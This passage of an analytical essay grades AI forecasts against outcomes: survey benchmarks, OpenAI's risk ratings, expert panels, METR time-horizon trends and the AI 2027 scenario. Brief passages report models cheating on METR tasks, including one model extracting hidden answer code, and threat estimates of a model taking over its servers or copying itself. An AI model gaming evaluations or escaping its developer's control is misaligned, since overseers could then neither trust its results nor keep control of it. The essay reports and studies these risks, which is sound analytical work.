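The ceiling doesn't explain the whole overshoot, because scores were behind expectations before they came near it. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could have raised their scores. Since faulty tests lowered scores, a seven-point miss is weak evidence of whether AI systems improved at programming more slowly than forecasters expected.

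### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

The survey question closest to safety practice was how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. Under its 2023 safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated risk in each of four areas as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher risk level by the end of 2025, not counting the effect of any safeguards.

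| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

The average Brier score for the three questions with answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored. Most of the 0.26 comes from the 30% forecast on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI attributes this error mainly to respondents underestimating how much AI could help non-experts with biology, and partly to their overestimating OpenAI's incentive to under-report.

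The poor average also depends on how one question was resolved. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and began to track biological and chemical risks under new definitions. AI Digest then expected to leave the question about those risks unresolved, but it was counted as a yes in the final grading. Without it, the average Brier score would be 0.14, much better than forecasting 50% on every question. The other two answers are more certain, because OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, had reached medium on cybersecurity and its o3-mini model had reached medium on autonomy before the framework changed.

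The persuasion question was void because OpenAI removed the category in the same revision. The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its tools and investigations of misuse. For a forecaster of safety practice, the removal matters more than the rating would have, because it changed which dangers the framework covered. The survey had no question about such changes, though one on whether OpenAI would drop or redefine any of the four categories by the end of 2025 would have had a clear answer.

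Each of the three yes answers required OpenAI to report that one of its models had become more dangerous, although competitive pressure might have encouraged it to stay silent. In the same year, the company rewrote the framework that defined the ratings. Forecasters who expected OpenAI to hide bad news were therefore wrong, as were those who expected the framework to stay the same.

### Near-term accuracy and long-term views

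AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. It suggests that these results, taken naively, would mean AI is roughly on track to reach that level in 2030.

The survey gives little support for this inference. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. As Epoch AI explains, a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think those scores are a poor guide to when AI will replace human workers.

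The AI Futures Project's own staff did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 on the leaderboard, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench and on public concern, where the median respondent overestimated the reaction. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. In each case they overestimated progress.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

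AI Digest's respondents chose to take part, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute selected prominent specialists for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

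The institute plans to survey the panel every month for three years, in waves that each cover one subject. Most questions in the early waves concern 2030 or 2040, so few have answers yet. The institute also planned waves on harmful incidents and on AI safety, which could add to the limited record on safety practice. The first indications of accuracy come from capability questions, and most suggest the experts' forecasts were too low.

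In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The outcome for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%, which the median expert had expected by the end of 2030.

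The gap is based on very few problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of the set's 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time, so GPT-5.2 was probably better than the experts had expected any model to be. But the forecast was of the best score by any model, and many models are tested on sets of problems that change over time, so luck can raise the record but not lower it. Forecasters should therefore expect the record to be somewhat higher than the best model's true ability.

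In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase the experts had expected by December had occurred within three weeks, though time horizon measurements are rough and a single one could be well off.

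In this survey, unlike in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were sometimes less cautious than the experts. The median superforecaster expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Since mid-2025, superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts, though from a lower starting point.

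Early results like these tend to exaggerate how often forecasts are too low. If a question asks for the best score by the end of the year, a high score in May can already show that a forecast was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until December. Overestimates and underestimates can be counted fairly only after the questions close.

### What 23% meant on FrontierMath

The institute's launch announcement said that 23% of experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues define saturation as a score of at least 90% on Tiers 1 to 3, the benchmark's main set of problems. The 23% is the share of experts whose own median forecast was at least 90%, not the probability that experts gave to saturation. An expert who gave saturation a 40% chance would have a median forecast below 90% and would not be counted. The median expert expected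 a score of 75%, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). If some of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a score of 90% would be easier to reach on the new version. The institute will have to decide which version its question refers to.

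Even so, the median forecast of 75% now looks much too low. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model has therefore probably passed 75% on the easier tiers too, about four years earlier than the median expert expected.

### The dispute over the progress scenarios

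In LEAP's first wave, Murphy and colleagues also asked about the overall speed of AI progress, using three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the original report, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

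The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than how probable each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a poll predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, that doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

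The two numbers can differ even for a careful forecaster. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and that 10% would choose it by mistake if it did not. Her expected vote share for "rapid" is then 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. Another expert with the same beliefs might ignore the wording and answer 25%. Nobody can tell from the answers which question each person had in mind.

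Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question in a reply to Bouchard. He said that asking for predictions of other people's judgements let the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. The institute had used a similar method, reciprocal scoring, in its 2022 tournament. By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

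The correction did not settle Bouchard's other objection, that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no option that described their view, and the scenarios may have influenced what they considered normal. Murphy replied that people could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. His second point suggests that respondents disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 as well as about the future. The benchmark and time-horizon forecasts don't have this problem, because each predicts a number that someone will measure.

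### The AI Digest survey for 2026

AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026. The AI Futures Project, which helped design the survey, lists the subjects as benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI helps people do their work. The questions resolve on 31 December 2026, so nobody can score the forecasts yet.

One question is how quickly METR's time horizons are doubling. Manifold, a prediction market, has a matching question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, whose answer will be the doubling time that best fits METR's data as of 31 December 2026. If METR releases a clear successor to its task set that is comparable in difficulty, the answer will come from the new set. The 2025 question on biological and chemical risk had no such rule for a change in the measure during the year.

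## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

AI Digest's 2026 survey asks how fast METR's time horizons are doubling, because a starting horizon and a doubling time give a forecast for any later date. In January 2026, METR published doubling times that ranged from about three months to more than six, so two forecasters who expect the trend to continue could predict very different time horizons for the end of the year.

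### From task results to a doubling time

METR estimates the human time for most tasks as the geometric mean of the times professionals took when they succeeded. Each AI system now makes six independent attempts at a task, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw instead of doing the work. The 50% horizon comes from a fitted curve, which hides uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

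To find the trend, METR plots the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time, d. If a model has a horizon of H0 and the trend continues, the longest horizon t days after its release will be

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. From that date to 31 December 2026 is 402 days. The forecast depends on which of METR's three doubling times goes into the formula:

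| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.05 | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.07 | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.54 | 124 hours |

The highest forecast is more than five times the lowest, although all three use the same formula and starting point. The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Starting from those limits and using the doubling time since 2023 gives forecasts of 24 and 102 hours.

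### Which window to use

A trend fitted over a long period includes more models, so one odd result affects it less, but it can average over years in which progress had different causes. Kwa and colleagues originally found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024.

The best argument for a shorter window is that reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures clearly accelerated at about that time. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and works best when a program can check them. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons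 were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. A forecaster who accepts this explanation should extrapolate the fast trend only for as long as she expects its cause to last.

Part of the fast trend also comes from a change in the tasks. On METR's old set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. When METR moved to a set of 228, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven systems that METR measured on both sets. One doubling on the old set corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Dividing 109 days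 by 1.206 gives 90 days, almost the same as METR's new doubling time.

Switching from the old tasks to the new ones doubles the forecast. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, which grows to 62 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubles every 109 days. The new tasks give 124 hours for the same model and date.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast and retraction

Ajeya Cotra, who reviewed the 2021 and 2022 tournaments with Kelsey Piper and now works at METR, published a forecast of this kind on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and withdrew it there within two months. On 14 January, she forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was about 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, which she thought would actually be about 40 hours.

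Cotra started from the long-run pace of slightly less than two doublings a year, which implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. The increase was small compared with the 62 hours implied by METR's old tasks and the trend since 2024. She may have been cautious because, as she wrote on Planned Obsolescence, she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in AI Digest's survey for 2025.

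Her other forecasts suggested a longer horizon. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, close to its recent pace of 15.5 points a year. Naam's critique of these extrapolations, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon follows the same rule, 15 points would mean three doublings, from 289 minutes to about 39 hours. Cotra based her index forecast on the recent trend but her horizon forecast mostly on the long-run trend.

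Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The new measurement was weak evidence for such a large change. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out about 75 days after Opus 4.5, and METR's three doubling times would have predicted horizons of about 7, 8 and 10 hours by then. All three are inside the interval, so the result could not show which trend was right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." It concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

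Cotra still had good reason to raise her median. From a starting point of 12 hours, even the slowest trend, the one since 2019, leads to 38 hours by the end of the year, and the trends since 2023 and 2024 lead to 68 and 155 hours. A year-end horizon of 24 hours was no longer a sensible median, though it remained possible, since the slowest trend would lead to it if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 7.6 hours.

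The jump to more than 100 hours is harder to justify. If Cotra's January distribution was roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), it gave a horizon that long only about a 1% chance. One imprecise result should rarely turn a 1% possibility into the middle estimate. Her January range was probably too narrow, and her March guess may have been too high.

She did have other evidence. METR's set included 19 software engineering tasks that it expected to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would each take one person weeks or months. However, these projects had unusually precise specifications.

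Cotra also argued that very long tasks might not be much harder than long ones. Programmers can't easily split the work of fixing one bug, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much larger projects by having some copies manage others. She doubted that this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. If it works even partly, though, the measured horizon could rise sharply after a modest gain in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a broader version of this objection. No known scale of AI capability has equal steps, so exponential growth in a measure need not mean exponential growth in ability.

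### The measurement ceiling

METR soon had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. On 8 May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people took on only five of them and had estimated the times for the rest. A result of "at least 16 hours" is compatible with all three year-end forecasts in the table.

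In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR arrived at three incompatible time horizons for Sol, depending on how it treated the cheating.

How cheating is scored can change a model's 50% horizon. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times, succeeding honestly twice, cheating to succeed twice and failing twice. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success and 50% if the cheating attempts are left out. If all tasks of that length went the same way, the 50% horizon would be below 16 hours under the first rule, above 16 hours under the second and exactly 16 hours under the third. A forecasting question about the horizon therefore needs a rule for scoring cheating.

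On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

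These second-hand figures allow a rough check of the January trends. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 283 days after Opus 4.5. For that date, the trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 predicted 14, 24 and 49 hours. If a work week means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, the trend since 2024 came closest, and the trend since 2019 was too low by a factor of almost three. But the new tasks may have changed the measured growth, as METR's previous revision did.

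On the same assumption, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, while her March guess was at least 2.5 times the horizon reported in November. The January forecast, which she had withdrawn, was therefore closer at that point. Her March guess could still be roughly right about what AI can do by the end of the year, because the horizon will reach about 85 hours on 31 December if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's release.

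METR may not report such a figure in time to count for Cotra's January question. It usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it doesn't test every model. The extrapolation formula also doesn't account for developers delaying or withholding models, so a change in safety practice could make a forecast of released models too high.

A related forecast was too low by a wider margin. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how long a task models can complete without writing out intermediate reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is 8 minutes to an hour because Astra nearly reached the ceiling of the tasks, but even 8 minutes exceeds the forecast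 for 2028.

The doubling time may have shortened again since January. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) in October 2026 as a year earlier. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, so the pace of the best models overall may have changed less.

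### The case for a flattening curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve that flattens fits METR's data about as well as one that keeps doubling. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes. A 50% error on a two-minute horizon adds 1 to the sum of squared errors, while the same percentage error on a 160-minute horizon adds 6,400. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives the two errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable, that they judged theirs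 on the same data they used to fit it, and that they did not intend it as a rigorous forecast.

Measurements of later models have ruled out this particular curve. It reaches half its final height at its inflection point, in June 2025. The leading models released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve should level off at a little over three hours. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in December, but the researchers' list of models ended in November. The interval for Opus 4.5 was wide enough to include three hours, but the interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours.

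Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to refute. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for the gain from reasoning. The basic-ability curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. A succession of such curves can look exponential while developers keep finding new techniques, but growth flattens when they stop finding them.

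An S-curve's percentage growth rate has halved by the time it reaches its inflection point. If reasoning had followed the fitted curve, horizons should therefore have been doubling noticeably more slowly by the middle of 2026. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no such slowdown, though one update on new tasks can't settle the question. METR objects to S-curve fits because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, the early data can't show that a ceiling is far away.

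### The capability index as a cross-check

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers another way to forecast the horizon, using results from many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score C on their original scale predicts its horizon fairly well:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives a predicted horizon of about three hours. The best scores had been rising by 0.55 a year, which multiplies the predicted horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubles it about every four months. Continuing this trend from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives 52 hours on 31 December 2026, with a range of 31 to 96 hours based on the 95% interval for the yearly gain. METR's trend since 2023 gives a similar estimate of 45 hours, but the two methods are not fully independent, because Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to derive the formula.

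The backtest extended the index's trend from September 2024, and its forecast was only slightly too low a year later. That is encouraging for forecasts of the index, but small errors in the index become large errors in the horizon. If the index forecast is 0.1 too low, the actual horizon is about 45% longer than predicted, and if it is 0.2 too low, the horizon is about twice as long as predicted. The backtest also covers only one year, so it is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over longer periods.

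### Dependence on METR's tasks

Costa audited the public evidence available by 12 August 2026 on a sample of 62 AI systems. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from the January edition of METR's time horizon, so a flaw in METR's tasks could affect most of Costa's record. Only seven systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training, which leaves very little data for forecasters who want to predict horizons from planned computing power.

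Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the human times as coming from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, every time horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length, however, would distort the doubling time. METR's figures are most vulnerable to this on its longest tasks, where it relies mainly on estimates.

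Data from AI companies suggest that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter in real work. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the capability index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That could explain much of the gap, but would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

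Work that requires judgement may explain part of the remaining gap. METR's November update included such tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam also finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Researchers may have given AI harder work as it improved, which would hold down its success rate on tasks of a given length. Whatever the cause, anyone who uses the horizon to predict when coding will be automated, as the *AI 2027* scenario did, has to estimate both how fast the horizon will double and how the gap between METR's tasks and real work will change.

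## AI 2027: a scenario graded against events

Most forecasters in the 2021 and 2022 tournaments expected too little progress on language and mathematics. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, predicts very fast progress, so it is a test of the opposite error. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads the world in AI. OpenBrain's AI agents speed up its research on algorithms by 50% in early 2026 and take over its coding in early 2027. By the end of 2027, AI surpasses humans at every task. The scenario gives dates and figures for many of these steps so that people can later check them.

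The scenario puts this breakthrough in 2027, which its authors thought likelier than any other single year, but their median forecasts were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says this timeline was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, a similar but slightly stronger milestone, was 2030. That would mean progress at about a third of the scenario's pace, so events could fall well behind the scenario and still move faster than Lifland expected.

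### How the authors measured the pace

Staff at the AI Futures Project listed the scenario's dated quantities and estimated how far each had moved. They divided this by the movement they had predicted to get a pace, where 100% means that events are on schedule. For example, they predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, so the pace was about 19%. They averaged the paces of different measures to get an overall figure.

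A pace above 50% on such a measure means the scenario was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change. At a pace of 65%, for example, the scenario's error is 35% of the predicted gain, compared with 65% for a forecast of no change. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of no change was closer.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project put overall progress through the end of 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Some predictions did much better than others:

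| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The closer race matters for safety practice because a company one month ahead of its rivals has less room to delay a release than one nine months ahead.

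### Why the overall figure moved

The 65% figure depends on how the authors weighted their predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got 58 to 66%. This was reasonable because they were more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power could achieve than about how much companies would buy.

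The grade for a single measure could depend on which version of the forecast it was compared with. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in a graph the authors had shared in 2025, but that graph contained an error. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a central path from their actual model.

In July 2026, the authors added a note that the overall pace was more like 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were combined. If the measures had stayed the same, the rise from 65% to 75% would imply a marked acceleration. A pace of 65% means about 5.9 months of the scenario's progress in the nine months to the end of 2025, and a pace of 75% means about 12.4 months in the 16.5 months to mid-August 2026. The difference would be 6.5 months of progress in the first 7.5 months of 2026, a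 pace of 87%.

But part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what was graded. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had a poor result, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. It also split research uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, into separate estimates for public and internal systems. The forecasters also grade their own work and have to estimate some of the outcomes themselves, although they publish the individual estimates.

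### The predictions that failed

Research uplift was far behind schedule, mostly because the authors' starting estimate was too high. They published the scenario before METR released its randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which open-source developers took longer with AI than without it. The authors then lowered their estimate for early 2025. By the end of that year, they thought uplift was about at the level they had originally estimated for the start, according to a reply from the AI Futures Project to a reader.

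An invented example shows how this affects the grade. Suppose the scenario predicted that uplift would rise from 1.2x to 1.5x, but later estimates showed a rise from 1.05x to 1.25x. Uplift gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.30 if measured from the original starting point of 1.2x, or 17% of the predicted pace. It gained 0.20 if measured from the corrected starting point of 1.05x, or 67% of the predicted pace. The first figure reflects how far behind schedule uplift is, while the second is a better guide to how fast it is growing.

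AI 2027 made its biggest predictive error about public concern over AI, according to its authors. The survey they used to measure concern showed no increase. But they think AI has become much more prominent in public life over the past year, and wonder whether they chose the wrong measure.

AI 2027 also predicted a strong reaction from China's government. In its account of mid-2026, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research, and a collective led by one company comes to control almost half of the country's computing power for AI. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found no sign of such a programme, though its researchers say they are not experts on China. The scenario was much more accurate in estimating that China's best models would be about six months behind, as the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of about seven months.

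In both cases, AI 2027 overestimated how strongly people outside the AI companies would react to rapid progress, just as AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern in 2025.

### The security prediction

The scenario's clearest prediction about safety practice is that OpenBrain reaches security level 3 by mid-2026, up from level 2 at the start of the year. The levels come from RAND, a research organisation, and rank developers by the attackers they can withstand:

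| Level | Attackers | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making low-priority attacks | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and disgruntled employees | up to $1 million |
| 4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies | up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, at top priority | up to $1 billion |

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, applies these levels separately to a model's weights and algorithmic secrets. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. A developer reaches level 3 for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping a level 3 attacker who tries to steal them within two months.

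Dean expected leading US companies to reach level 3 for weights in 2026 because their incentives would change. In 2025, giving many employees access to the weights helped research, and freely available Chinese models were close enough to the best US ones that theft mattered less. By 2026, a stolen model would help a rival do AI research faster, so a lead of a few months would be worth protecting. The main technical step would be restricting the fast internet connections out of data centres. Dean was forecasting that companies would adapt to competitive pressure by improving their safety practice.

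Dean did not expect the same improvement for algorithmic secrets. A thief would need to copy terabytes of data to steal a model's weights, but only about a kilobyte of text to steal an important research idea. Around 2,000 employees would have access to such ideas in 2026, and many could probably reproduce them from memory.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve level 3 on RAND's scale, because they were not yet secure against their own AI agents. It added that the companies might do better if only the security of model weights were considered, and that it was unclear how to account for AI agents on the scale.

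The judgement is a reasonable warning about the companies' security, but it doesn't settle whether Dean's prediction failed. RAND's levels describe human attackers with budgets and teams. Dean separately estimated the danger from a developer's own AI, as the chance that a model would take over its servers or copy itself elsewhere. Counting AI agents as level 3 attackers adds a threat that the original definition didn't include. A company could have met Dean's standard for protecting model weights and still have too little control over its agents.

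Outsiders can't easily check the original standard either. A company with no known thefts may still have less than a 95% chance of stopping one, since capable thieves may not have tried or may have succeeded unnoticed. A gradable forecast would need a test, such as whether an outside team with a $1 million budget can extract the weights within two months.

Predictions about how AI systems behave had similar problems. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025, chatbots in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project considers this a possible counterexample, but the prediction covered only behaviour that users had not encouraged, and users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour. A reader of the project's grading objected that capability claims were being graded rigorously, while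 claims about alignment, meaning whether a model follows its developer's intentions, could not be tested until something went badly wrong. The pace calculation also left out the security level, so the 70 to 90% figure doesn't measure how fast safety practice improved.

### Forecasting from coding uplift

The AI Futures Project uses its gradings and a mathematical model to forecast when the "automated coder" will arrive. This is AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. Three months later, after strong results from new AI models, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

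Those forecasts relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In August 2026, the authors gave the most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

The simple version of the method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is U now and d is the doubling time in months, the wait until it reaches a target T is

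months = d × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, uplift would reach the target in May 2028. The full model has a median target of 32x, which would add only three or four months.

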